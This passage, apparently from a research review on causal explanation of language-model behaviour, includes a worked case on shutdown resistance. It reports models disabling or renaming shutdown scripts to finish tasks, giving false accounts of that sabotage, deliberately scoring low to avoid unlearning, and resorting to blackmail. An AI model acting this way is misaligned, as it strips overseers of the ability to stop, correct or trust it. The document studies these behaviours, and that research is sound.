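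The mathematics result fits the idea that models depend more on their written steps when they have to calculate. The broader conclusion does not follow, because an agent forced to start from a false claim about the climate may notice the error and correct it, as Khanzadeh acknowledges often happened. An unchanged answer then shows only that the agent can recover from a planted mistake, and its reasoning may still influence its answers under normal conditions.

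The numbers are also hard to reconcile. Khanzadeh describes 500 questions but bases the overall result on 30 reasoning traces. A rate that rounds to 92% requires at least 12 cases and one that rounds to 96% requires at least 23, for a total of 35, so the rates for the separate subjects cannot come from those 30 traces alone.

Sometimes a model's answer can't be traced to a single sentence in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected 40 cases in which the reasoning reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of the reasoning under the same question without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices throughout the reasoning.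 The hinted reasoning also contained "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that the model reconsidered less.

### Replacing tool results and repairing steps

Tool results are often easier to change than reasoning. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) studies an agent that searches for documents over several steps. The experimenters delete one of the ten documents in a list of results, keep the earlier steps unchanged, and let the agent continue. They repeat this for every document at every search step.

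The paper attributes any later difference solely to the missing document. This is justified only if the agent would have repeated its original run exactly with the list unchanged. If its behaviour varies by chance, the analyst must also restart runs with the list unchanged and compare the two groups. Deleting a document also moves the ones below it up a place, so an agent that favours items near the top may respond to the new order.

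Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, look for steps in a failed run that would rescue it if corrected. A language model suggests up to three corrections to a step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them leads to success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. But on three of the four sets of tasks, a model predicted what would have happened after the correction, and the agent did not continue the run. Only 201 of the repairs come from the programming tasks, where the system ran the corrected code.

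A successful repair is also weaker evidence of a cause than it seems. One of the three attempts may succeed by chance, and a correction that supplies the right answer can make a run succeed even if the original mistake was elsewhere. A fair comparison would give the agent three new attempts at the same step without a correction.

An agent's steps can interact in the same way as features of a prompt. Shah built an artificial agent that fails only if two decisions both go wrong. The figures imply that each decision goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent redoes it. If one decision stays wrong, redoing the other lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, a drop of 70 points. Redoing both lowers the rate to 9%, a further drop of 21 points. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, averages these two drops and gives each decision 45.5 points. Shah's program estimated 44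 and 45 points for the two decisions, and close to zero for an irrelevant third step.

This divides the blame sensibly, but it doesn't show how the causes combine. The deadline and the note about slow tests would get 42.5 points each, although either is enough on its own. The error needs both "max" and "min", yet they would get similar scores of 37 and 47.

### Faulty edits and faulty measurements

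It is often unclear what an edit has changed. Singh and colleagues call this the method's main difficulty, although they also found the method to be the most effective way to check a hypothesis. When they varied who would receive the email, Kimi K2.5 added a warning in 88% of runs for the company's board, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. They infer that the recipient's financial stake matters. But a board, unlike most landlords, is also entitled to know about the company's clients. An email to a landlord who has invested in the company would help separate the two explanations.

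The classifier that answers the yes/no question makes mistakes too. Suppose it misses a share m of real cases and wrongly reports the behaviour in a share f of the others. If the edit doesn't affect these error rates, then

```
measured difference = true difference × (1 − m − f)
```

With m = 10% and f = 5%, a true difference of 60 points would appear as 51. Such errors make differences look smaller, but they do not produce a difference where there is none.

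An edit that also affects the classifier can produce an apparent effect even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed. For randomNum, the classifier had to judge whether the answer treated "the 'max' parameter" as the upper limit. After the renaming there was no such parameter, so a strict classifier might have answered no for every response, whatever range Gemma gave. The other results make this unlikely, because with the same question the classifier still detected errors in 57% of answers with "upper" and "lower" and 10% with "multiplier" and "offset". Shah recommends using fixed rules instead of a model as judge where possible, and here a program could check whether the answer gave 2 to 11.

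A model may also respond to the wording of an edit rather than to the feature the analyst meant to change. If rewording a sentence shifts the rate of a behaviour by 10 percentage points even when the meaning stays the same, an analyst who samples one edited version 1,000 times would measure that shift precisely but attribute it to the wrong cause. To check for this, the analyst can write several versions of each edit, along with some rewordings that leave the feature in place, and compare the two groups.

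Sometimes the wording of a prompt is itself the cause of a model's behaviour. In one of the CHIVE investigations, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was replaced with "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. This pair of prompts doesn't show whether the model responds to the word "hooked" or to any suggestion of addiction. Trying "addicted to" and "obsessed with" would help settle this.

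## Why models resisted shutdown, a worked case

In July 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, reported that language models sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025, *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*). The researchers gave each model simple problems to solve on a computer, and partway through, the model received a notice that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models, including o3, still sabotaged the shutdown in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed the instruction every time.

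At least three explanations fit these results:

- Self-preservation: the model tends to keep itself running, whatever its task.
- Task completion: the model works around anything that would stop it from finishing, and a shutdown is one such obstacle.
- Unclear priority: the model has instructions to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and nothing settles which comes first.

The right remedy depends on the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* illustrates this with a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough, but a model that meant to escape monitoring would get around the filter.

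The models' own accounts did not establish why they resisted shutdown. OpenAI does not show users the full reasoning of these models, so Schlatter and colleagues asked the models afterwards what they had done. Many admitted the sabotage and said they needed to finish the task. Others gave false accounts, including one that claimed to have followed "developer instructions to override shutdown" when its instructions were the opposite.

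### The Google DeepMind experiments

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) reports what Google DeepMind's interpretability team found when it rebuilt the test using transcripts that Palisade had published. The team could read the reasoning of its own company's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the test, the agent runs a command, next_task, to get each maths problem, and must submit all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a notice that the next call will shut the machine down, so an agent that makes the call loses its chance to submit.

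The researchers changed the user's message or the timing of the shutdown, and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Immediate compliance | What the change tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7% | Nothing; this is the baseline |
| The user warns of a possible shutdown and tells the model to comply | 84% | Whether the model resists only because nobody told it to allow a shutdown |
| The user also gives the shutdown priority over all other instructions | 100% | Unclear priority |
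| The user adds that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% | Self-preservation, by raising the stakes |
| The shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% | Task completion, by removing the reason to carry on |

The team had revised the wording while watching Gemini, so it might have worked only for that model. They therefore tried it on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Both complied in every run with the two clarified messages and when the shutdown came last, in tests of 500 runs. (A clean record in 1,000 runs still allows a true rate of up to about 0.3%.)

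The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to call next_task, so the 7% figure does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. In many of those runs, it tried to submit early or save the results, which is a reasonable way to respect both instructions. With the advance warning, the non-compliant actions ranged from listing the files to renaming the shutdown script or removing its permission to run. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so a model that listed the files and then let the shutdown happen would pass Palisade's test but fail this one. This difference probably explains much of the gap between Gemini's perfect record in Palisade's first report and its 84% here.

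Gemini's reasoning supports the explanation that models resisted shutdown in order to complete their tasks. Whenever the warned model failed to call next_task, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish its main task, or at least to keep its progress.

Gemini also often treated the shutdown as a puzzle. A language-model judge, with people checking a sample of its decisions, looked for runs in which Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. It found this in 33% of the roughly 930 non-compliant runs in the original version and 89% of the roughly 160 in the version with the advance warning. The warning therefore cut the non-compliant runs in which Gemini didn't raise this possibility from about 620 to about 18, but those in which it did only from about 310 to about 140. The warning seems to have prevented nearly all the ordinary cases and left mainly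 those in which Gemini treated the shutdown as a possible puzzle.

However, Google DeepMind doesn't report how often Gemini suspected a puzzle in the runs where it complied. If it did so just as often in those runs, the suspicion would not explain why it resisted in the others. Nobody varied the suspicion experimentally either, for example by making the shutdown look like routine maintenance.

One reader objected that the advance warning was hardly ambiguous. If a teacher set a maths quiz and said that anyone who came to take your pen could have it, you would not hide the pen. The researchers replied that an escape room is a better comparison. A player who hears that picking up the key will end the game early may well assume that the real puzzle is to get the key without ending the game.

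### Palisade's larger study

Clearer instructions did not always stop models from resisting shutdown in Palisade's tests. Its first report tested four increasingly firm messages, the firmest of which said that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". When a less firm message told models to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", codex-mini, an OpenAI coding model, still prevented it in 47% of runs. Futurism reported in autumn 2025 that, according to Palisade, removing the ambiguity lowered resistance but often did not eliminate it.

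The full study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), followed in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. It covered more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown to complete the task. Even with an explicit instruction not to interfere, the highest rate of subversion was 97% (95% interval 96% to 98%).

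The different definitions of compliance cannot explain why Google DeepMind found no resistance after clarifying its message, because its definition was the stricter one. The exact wording explains at least part of the difference in results, since Palisade's messages worked less well than Google DeepMind's in Google DeepMind's version of the test. Palisade also tested more models, and a message that works on three of them may not work on the other ten.

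A small replication also suggests that the wording matters. In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project organised by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, ran Palisade's code on o4-mini. With an instruction from Palisade, the model bypassed the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of 1,000 runs in Palisade's results. With instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, it never did so in 100 runs. Both sets of 100 runs used Palisade's environment and definition of resistance, so these can't account for the difference. But the participant changed the system prompt, the user's message and the wording of the questions all at once, so the result does not show which change mattered.

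Google DeepMind's clarified message gave the shutdown priority and also told the model to keep calling next_task. The researchers added the second instruction because Gemini sometimes made no call at all, treating this as the way to accept the shutdown. The four messages in Palisade's first report tell the model that it must allow the shutdown, but not what to do next. Some of the clarified message's effect may therefore come from telling the model how to comply. Testing the two instructions separately and together, in both environments, would show how much each contributes.

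Palisade also found that the models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was moved into the system prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the models resisted because the instruction's priority was unclear. OpenAI trains its models to put a developer's instructions, which go in the system prompt, above a user's, so the move should have made the priority clearer. Palisade could not explain the result.

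The explanation could become true by definition. If an instruction counts as clear only when the model obeys it, no result could contradict the claim that "unclear priority causes resistance", and the claim cannot predict how a model will respond to a new message. The group "pictures that send the agent left" has the same fault, because an analyst can identify its members only by running the agent. People reading Palisade's firmest message would call its priority clear. The hypothesis needs a measure of clarity that does not depend on the model's response, such as ratings from readers who have not seen the results.

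### Does stopping a behaviour show what caused it?

An instruction can stop a behaviour by removing its cause or by outweighing it. Critics of the Google DeepMind experiments argued that the models may have had a reason to avoid shutdown that an explicit order outweighed.

A deliberately crude model shows which of the experiments can answer this objection. Suppose an agent resists when the combined pull of its task, T, and of its own survival, S, is greater than the force of the instruction to allow shutdown, I:

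```
resist if  T + S > I
```

Let I be 2 for an ordinary instruction and 5 for one that gives priority to the shutdown. Threatening to wipe the agent doubles S, and finishing the task reduces T to zero. The table compares three invented agents.

| Condition | Task only (T = 3, S = 0) | Survival only (T = 0, S = 3) | Both (T = 2, S = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction | Resists | Resists | Resists |
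| Shutdown has priority | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Shutdown has priority, agent faces wiping | Complies | Resists | Complies |
| Ordinary instruction, task finished | Complies | Resists | Complies |

All three agents complied once the shutdown had priority, so this experiment does not help explain why they resisted before. The agents differed in the last two conditions. Gemini complied in both, which counts against a strong survival motive but not against a weak one. Google DeepMind likewise wrote in its post that the results do not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, and that the test is too noisy to measure one.

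The last condition is the better test of a survival motive because it removes the task without strengthening the instruction. The test is imperfect because Google DeepMind also changed the form of the message. During the task, the model learned that its next call would cause a shutdown, whereas after the task it received a direct instruction to shut down, which may be easier to obey.

Palisade ran its own survival tests, with mixed results. Changing "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down" reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models. Telling the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again" increased resistance substantially in every model tested. This seems to contradict the 100% compliance that Google DeepMind found after threatening to wipe Gemini.

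The two results are compatible if a threat to survival makes a difference only when the instructions are too weak to outweigh it. In the crude model, an agent with T = 2 and S = 1 obeys an instruction of strength 3.5, disobeys it when a threat doubles S, and obeys again when the strength rises to 5. Google DeepMind added its threat to a message that already produced perfect compliance. It would have been more informative to add the threat of wiping to the version in which Gemini complied 84% of the time.

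An increase in resistance after such a threat does not prove a survival motive either. Palisade's researchers considered their warning particularly unrealistic and thought the models probably recognised it as fiction. A model might then be playing a common role from stories, the machine that fights to survive.

A reader of the first report tested another explanation, that the models behave as if they were still in training and a hidden grader were about to score their answers. The reader rewrote the prompt as a scoring rule in which the model earns points for the user's task until a shutdown notice arrives, after which only the shutdown earns points. Resistance fell to 0 in 100 runs for o3 and o4-mini and 1 in 100 for codex-mini. No model resisted more than twice in 100 runs when the reader added a line much like "you will never run again".

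This fits the idea of a hidden grader, but the scoring rule also makes the priority unmistakable. The reader had also clarified how to submit answers, and had adjusted the prompt while testing it on o4-mini and codex-mini. The results for o3 are the most convincing because o3 was not used in those adjustments.

### Are finishing the task and self-preservation rivals?

Part of the dispute is about what "self-preservation" means. Researchers have long argued that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a capable system would tend to avoid shutdown. They call such widely useful aims instrumentally convergent. On this view, disabling a shutdown script to finish a maths task counts as self-preservation, even if the model stays on only to complete the task.

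In the comments on the Google DeepMind post, one of the researchers distinguished a narrow form of this reasoning from a general one. In the narrow form, a model notices that a shutdown would keep it from completing its task and acts to stop the shutdown. In the general form, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. He thought instruction-following and the narrow form were enough to explain all the results, and he no longer regarded the case as evidence for the general form.

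His main critic thought the distinction mattered less, because a model that works out in every session that staying on will help with its current goal poses roughly the same risk as one with a lasting wish to survive. The researcher answered that if a goal comes from instructions, instructions can also limit it. A standing rule that shutdown always comes first may restrain a model that resists for the sake of its task, but he expected it to fail with a model that values its own survival across situations.

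The critic doubted that such rules would cover enough cases. An instruction about shutdown would not stop a model from reporting its user to the authorities, for example, and developers cannot list every useful but unwelcome action in advance. A third participant predicted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would not prevent the resistance unless it mentioned shutdown. The critic's opponent agreed, because the model does not know what the user wants in such a strange situation. Both sides therefore expected similar results from the next experiment and disagreed mainly about how worrying those results would be.

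Gemini resisted shutdown only when it had an unfinished task and its instructions left unclear whether shutdown took priority. Removing either condition brought full compliance, so task completion and unclear priority are not competing explanations in a causal summary either. Similarly, the error rate in randomNum was high only when the parameter names "max" and "min" were both present.

Palisade's own view is close to this. The title of its study names incomplete tasks as the cause, and Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control*, a fundraising appeal from December 2025, says that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks. *Position* presents the study as an investigation of self-preservation that lacked the controls to rule out simpler causes. That fairly describes what the original test could show, but it is less fair to Palisade, which treated a survival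 drive as one of several hypotheses.

### The summary that the evidence supports

A usable summary would be: "In the maths test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini sometimes avoid or delay a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. They comply if the user's message puts the shutdown first and tells them to keep asking for the next problem, or if they have already submitted their answers."

This summary covers three models from 2025 and messages close to the one Google DeepMind used. It does not cover codex-mini or whichever models had the highest rates in Palisade's larger study. The three models may still have a preference for survival, but any such preference was too weak to show under those conditions.

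Resistance may have other causes in other situations. A reader of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* cited an experiment in which Anthropic gave models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have the same aims. Most still resorted to blackmail. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the set-up, but suspected a combination. An unfinished task does not obviously explain the blackmail, so the summary of the maths test should not be extended to it.

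Most work published in 2026 uses different tests. In February, Palisade Research demonstrated shutdown resistance in a robot controlled by a language model, and found that explicit instructions reduced but did not eliminate it in simulated trials. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* discusses models that protect other models from shutdown, often without an explicit incentive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small model choose between "KEEP" and "STOP", and warns that choosing "KEEP" does not demonstrate a motive to survive. These results show that the behaviour is not confined to maths problems, but they do not establish whether the models of 2026 would respond to the edits in the same way as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

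### Designing a test of motive

The shutdown test became one of the main examples in a guide to building better ones. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (2026), draw on more than 20 test environments and recommend five properties:

1. The behaviour has several plausible causes, or none that is obvious.
2. Well-known tendencies from training, such as honesty, do not already predict it.
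3. The instructions have a single clear interpretation.
4. Nothing in the environment suggests the bad action or supplies an excuse for it.
5. The situation could plausibly occur in real use, and the model does not show signs of thinking that it is a test.

The first two properties make a case worth investigating, while the other three make its results easier to interpret. Palisade's test did well on the first property and badly on the third. Gerson and Aditya conclude that the resistance came from unclear instructions and "not self-preservation", a stronger claim than Google DeepMind's own conclusion.

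They also show how to repair a flawed test. In their version of an earlier experiment by Apollo Research, a model takes an arithmetic test and reads in a file that a score above 50% will prevent its deployment and lead to "unlearning", the removal of some of its abilities. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that could score nearly 100%, scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. In its reasoning, R1 often quoted a sentence about the testers wanting to find out whether it could be deployed, and took this to mean that the user wanted a low score. The low scores may therefore not have been the attempt at self-protection they appeared to be.

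Gerson and Aditya removed the sentence, lengthened the file and marked the passage about the consequences as for developers only. The share of low scores fell to 6.5%. In another version, they moved the passage to a list of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied, and the share fell to 4.2%. In o3, the edits reduced the share from 31.6% to zero.

These edits have the same weakness as the priority instruction in the shutdown test. Telling a model to ignore the passage about consequences makes the user's wishes clearer, but it also makes the threat less prominent, so a model that had been protecting itself might do so less often. A cleaner experiment would keep the threat as prominent as before and state plainly that the user wants the highest possible score. Another version could replace the threat with a harmless consequence and leave the confusing sentence in place. If the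 low scores continued, confusion would be enough to produce them.

Gerson and Aditya conclude from the shutdown case that if clarifying the priorities eliminates a behaviour, unclear instructions probably caused it. But as the crude model above shows, clarification also stops an agent whose motive is merely weaker than the new instruction, so a second experiment is needed. An analyst who suspects a particular motive should remove the reason for it while keeping the instruction the same, as Google DeepMind did by letting the model finish before shutdown.

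How hard the experimenters searched also matters. Palisade says that most current research on model behaviour produces existence proofs, which show that a model can behave in some way under some conditions. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), notes the criticism that deliberately searching for bad behaviour leaves its frequency in ordinary use unclear. Searching for a message that stops the behaviour has the same limitation. The figures of 47% and 0% are both correct for particular models and messages, but neither estimates how often a model would resist under ordinary users' instructions. To estimate that, an analyst would have to collect such instructions first and sample from them without choosing them for their effect.

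## Testing an explanation by what it predicts

It is easy to write a summary that fits experiments you have already seen. The summary of the shutdown test agrees with Google DeepMind's results because it summarises them. A harder test is whether the summary helps someone predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet.

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets an observer predict a model's behaviour on changed inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2023) applied it to the explanations that language models write in ordinary language. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, an observer will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If the model does give that answer, the explanation led the observer to a correct prediction, even though not all birds can fly.

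An explanation can also be true and still mislead. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that, for religious reasons, people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. An observer would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

### Precision, generality and gain

Chen and colleagues score an explanation on precision and generality. Precision is the share of the observer's predictions that are correct. Generality is the variety among the inputs for which the explanation implies a prediction.

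```
precision  = right predictions / inputs the explanation covers
generality = 1 − average similarity between two covered inputs
```

An explanation covers an input if the explanation and ordinary background knowledge together imply an answer. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores, while "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about chopsticks. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it covers a wider variety of inputs.

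Precision cannot show whether an explanation was of any use, since the observer might have predicted just as well without it. A test in two phases settles this. In the first phase, the observer sees the original input, the model's response and the changed input, and makes a prediction. In the second, the observer also sees the explanation and predicts again. The gain is the difference in accuracy. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide it by the room for improvement:

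```
gain            = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without
normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without)
```

A normalised gain of 1 means that the explanation removed every error, and a negative value means that it made the predictions worse.

Suppose a coding agent has submitted its work without running the tests, and an analyst tries 100 edited versions of the prompt. The agent skips the tests again on 80 versions and runs them on the other 20. An observer with no explanation predicts "skips" every time and is right 80 times. The table compares three explanations, assuming the observer still predicts "skips" for any prompt the explanation does not cover.

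| Explanation | Prompts covered | Precision | Right out of 100 | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80 | – | – |
| "It is careless" | 100 | 80% | 80 | 0 points | 0% |
| "It runs the tests if the user insists" | 5 | 100% | 85 | 5 points | 25% |
| "It skips the tests if there is a deadline" | 100 | 92% | 92 | 12 points | 60% |

"It is careless" has a precision of 80% but is worthless. The explanation about insisting is never wrong, but it covers only five prompts, and they are similar, so it would also score low on generality. The explanation about deadlines is the most useful, although eight of its predictions are wrong.

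Chen and colleagues found that explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84% on yes/no questions that require several facts. The experiments had no phase without the explanations, so it is unclear how much of this precision came from them. The content of the explanations evidently mattered, because precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen.

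People also rated how plausible each explanation was. The correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.01, compared with 0.39 between different people's ratings of the same explanation. An analyst therefore can't judge an explanation by how convincing it sounds, and training models to give explanations that people like may not make those explanations predict behaviour any better.

### Do interpretability tools improve prediction?

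Karvonen and colleagues used a test of this type to find out whether looking inside a model helps an observer predict its behaviour. They took 1,294 claims from the CHIVE investigations of Gemma-3-27B. Each claim stated that a particular prompt edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points, and the experiments had already shown whether it did. Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and gave the probability that each claim was true. It then did the same with access to one of three tools that read activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text:

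- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes the activations at a chosen word in ordinary language.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into a list of labelled features.

The measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the observer ranks a true claim above a false one. The figure of about 81% given earlier for Opus with only the transcript is an AUROC. Guessing scores 0.5. The score depends only on how the observer orders the claims, so an observer who gave every true claim a probability of 3% and every false one 2% would score 1.

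| What the observer had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three observers, and two of the tools made Gemini perform considerably worse. This result held when the model under study was Qwen3-8B, when the number of tool calls changed, and after an overnight search in which another Claude model tried to improve the prompts and settings.

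The tools reversed Opus's verdict on 8% to 16% of claims, usually to "the edit will make no difference". With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not, so the two effects roughly cancelled.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the autoencoder's descriptions. These often mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, only three had a description that stated a causal link between the two. Weaker hints of a link appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that did not, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could already infer from the transcript.

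Some hints misled the observer. In the Twitch case, the autoencoder's descriptions at the name "xqc" referred to famous streamers, although Gemma had only copied the name from another tool's default value. Without the autoencoder, the observer noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt and gave a probability of 0.56 that changing the default would matter. With the descriptions, that probability fell to 0.32.

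The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests called auditing games, in which researchers fine-tune a model to hide something, such as a secret word. In these games, an investigator can look for a concept that is active in the network but absent from the text. Ordinary behaviour leaves no such anomaly, because its cause is one of many features already in the prompt.

The test also suits a reader of transcripts, since CHIVE finds causes by editing the prompt. Activations might be more useful when the cause isn't visible in the text, for example if a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't write this down. Karvonen and colleagues accept that nobody needs a tool to answer their questions, because anyone who can sample the model can run the edit. They use the test as a stand-in for questions that can't be settled by an edit, and regard failure on the checkable cases as a bad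 sign for the others. Their result doesn't cover tools that change activations, which they had to exclude because using them would have come close to running the experiment itself.

### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

The CHIVE experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own transcripts, asked whether a given edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to answer correctly. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The larger model had run its own investigations, so its improvement cannot have come from a stronger model's choice of experiments.

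They then tested both models on the planted cues described earlier, which were not in the training data. The question was whether removing the cue would change the model's answer, and the correct reply was "yes" in half the cases. These accuracies are calculated from the published error rates.

| Model and cue | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
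| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, the small model almost always answered "yes" and the large one almost always "no", which explains the scores near 50%. Training helped in all four cases, but the trained model beat Opus, whose only information about the model was the transcript, in only one. On new claims from CHIVE, both trained models improved substantially and came within 0.03 of Opus's AUROC.

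A model could make such predictions from general knowledge of how it tends to behave, or from privileged access to information about its own internal state that no outsider has. To distinguish the two, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then repeated the experiment with claims about Llama. Each model's behaviour was predicted as well by the other model as by itself, so there was no sign of privileged access. An earlier study of the same two models had found signs of it in a test with planted cues. Karvonen and colleagues cannot explain the difference, but suggest that privileged access effects may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear on a wider range of behaviours.

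Explaining a behaviour is more useful than predicting the result of a named edit, because an explanation could reveal a cause that nobody had thought of. The researchers therefore trained models to write free-form explanations based on the CHIVE reports, and gave the explanations to five observer models of varying ability. Explanations from the untrained models did not help. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest observers but misled the strongest, which already predicted well from the transcript. The trained models had learned to name specific edits confidently, but the edits were often wrong.

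The planted cues show the same fault. After this training, Qwen3-8B named the user's opinion as the cause in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer, and in 82% of the cases where it had not. The model had learned to mention the cue, but had barely learned to distinguish when the cue affected its answer.

Success with planted cues may also fail to carry over to other changes. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that let an observer predict the models' answers to changed questions. With planted cues, the observer's score, which balances cases where the cue mattered against cases where it did not, rose by about 35 points, but its accuracy on more general follow-up questions rose by about 2 points. The improvement also did not extend to cues that count against an answer instead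 of for it.

### Studies in which explanations help

Mayne and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion after testing 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. In most tasks, a model read a short description of a person, made a judgement such as whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a second person whose description differed in one or two features. The second descriptions came from real datasets, so their combinations of features were realistic.

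Across 7,000 such pairs, explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions on average, by 4 to 11 percentage points. The normalised gain was 11% to 37%. This normalised gain varied greatly with the subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer twice. An observer who always knew Gemma-3-27B's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 91%, compared with 35% for its explanations.

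Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not actively intervening. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues also tested for privileged self-knowledge by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a higher normalised gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They conclude that models have access to information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

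The advantage is consistent but small. For example, the normalised gain for Gemma 3 models was 35.0% with their own explanations and 33.2% with other models' explanations. Across the five families, other models' explanations gave between 88% and 95% of the benefit. The observers were therefore helped mostly by information about the task, such as which symptoms point to heart disease.

Even the remaining advantage does not require a model to observe its own reasoning. Suppose one model generally treats age as the main risk factor for heart disease and another treats chest pain as the main one. Each could explain its answer by stating that belief, and that explanation would predict its own answers better than the other model's, even if neither model had any insight into how it reached a particular answer.

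In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. Three small models answered a question about a passage, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. The test used 1,204 such pairs of questions. The table shows the range of gains across the three models, with only exact matches counted as correct.

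| Explanation of the first answer | Gain |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 points |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer, measured by altering the text | 10 to 17 points |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 points |
| The single word that most influenced the answer | −1 to +1 points |

The reasoning improved predictions most, but much of the improvement was not specific to the model that produced the reasoning. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama by 24 points and predictions of the other two models by an average of 18 points. One piece of reasoning noted that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which would help anyone predict how a competent reader would answer a question about the Eastern office.

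People seem to benefit less than model observers. In an earlier experiment, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. When they saw its explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain is about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. The explanations may therefore have made people more confident without making them much better at predicting.

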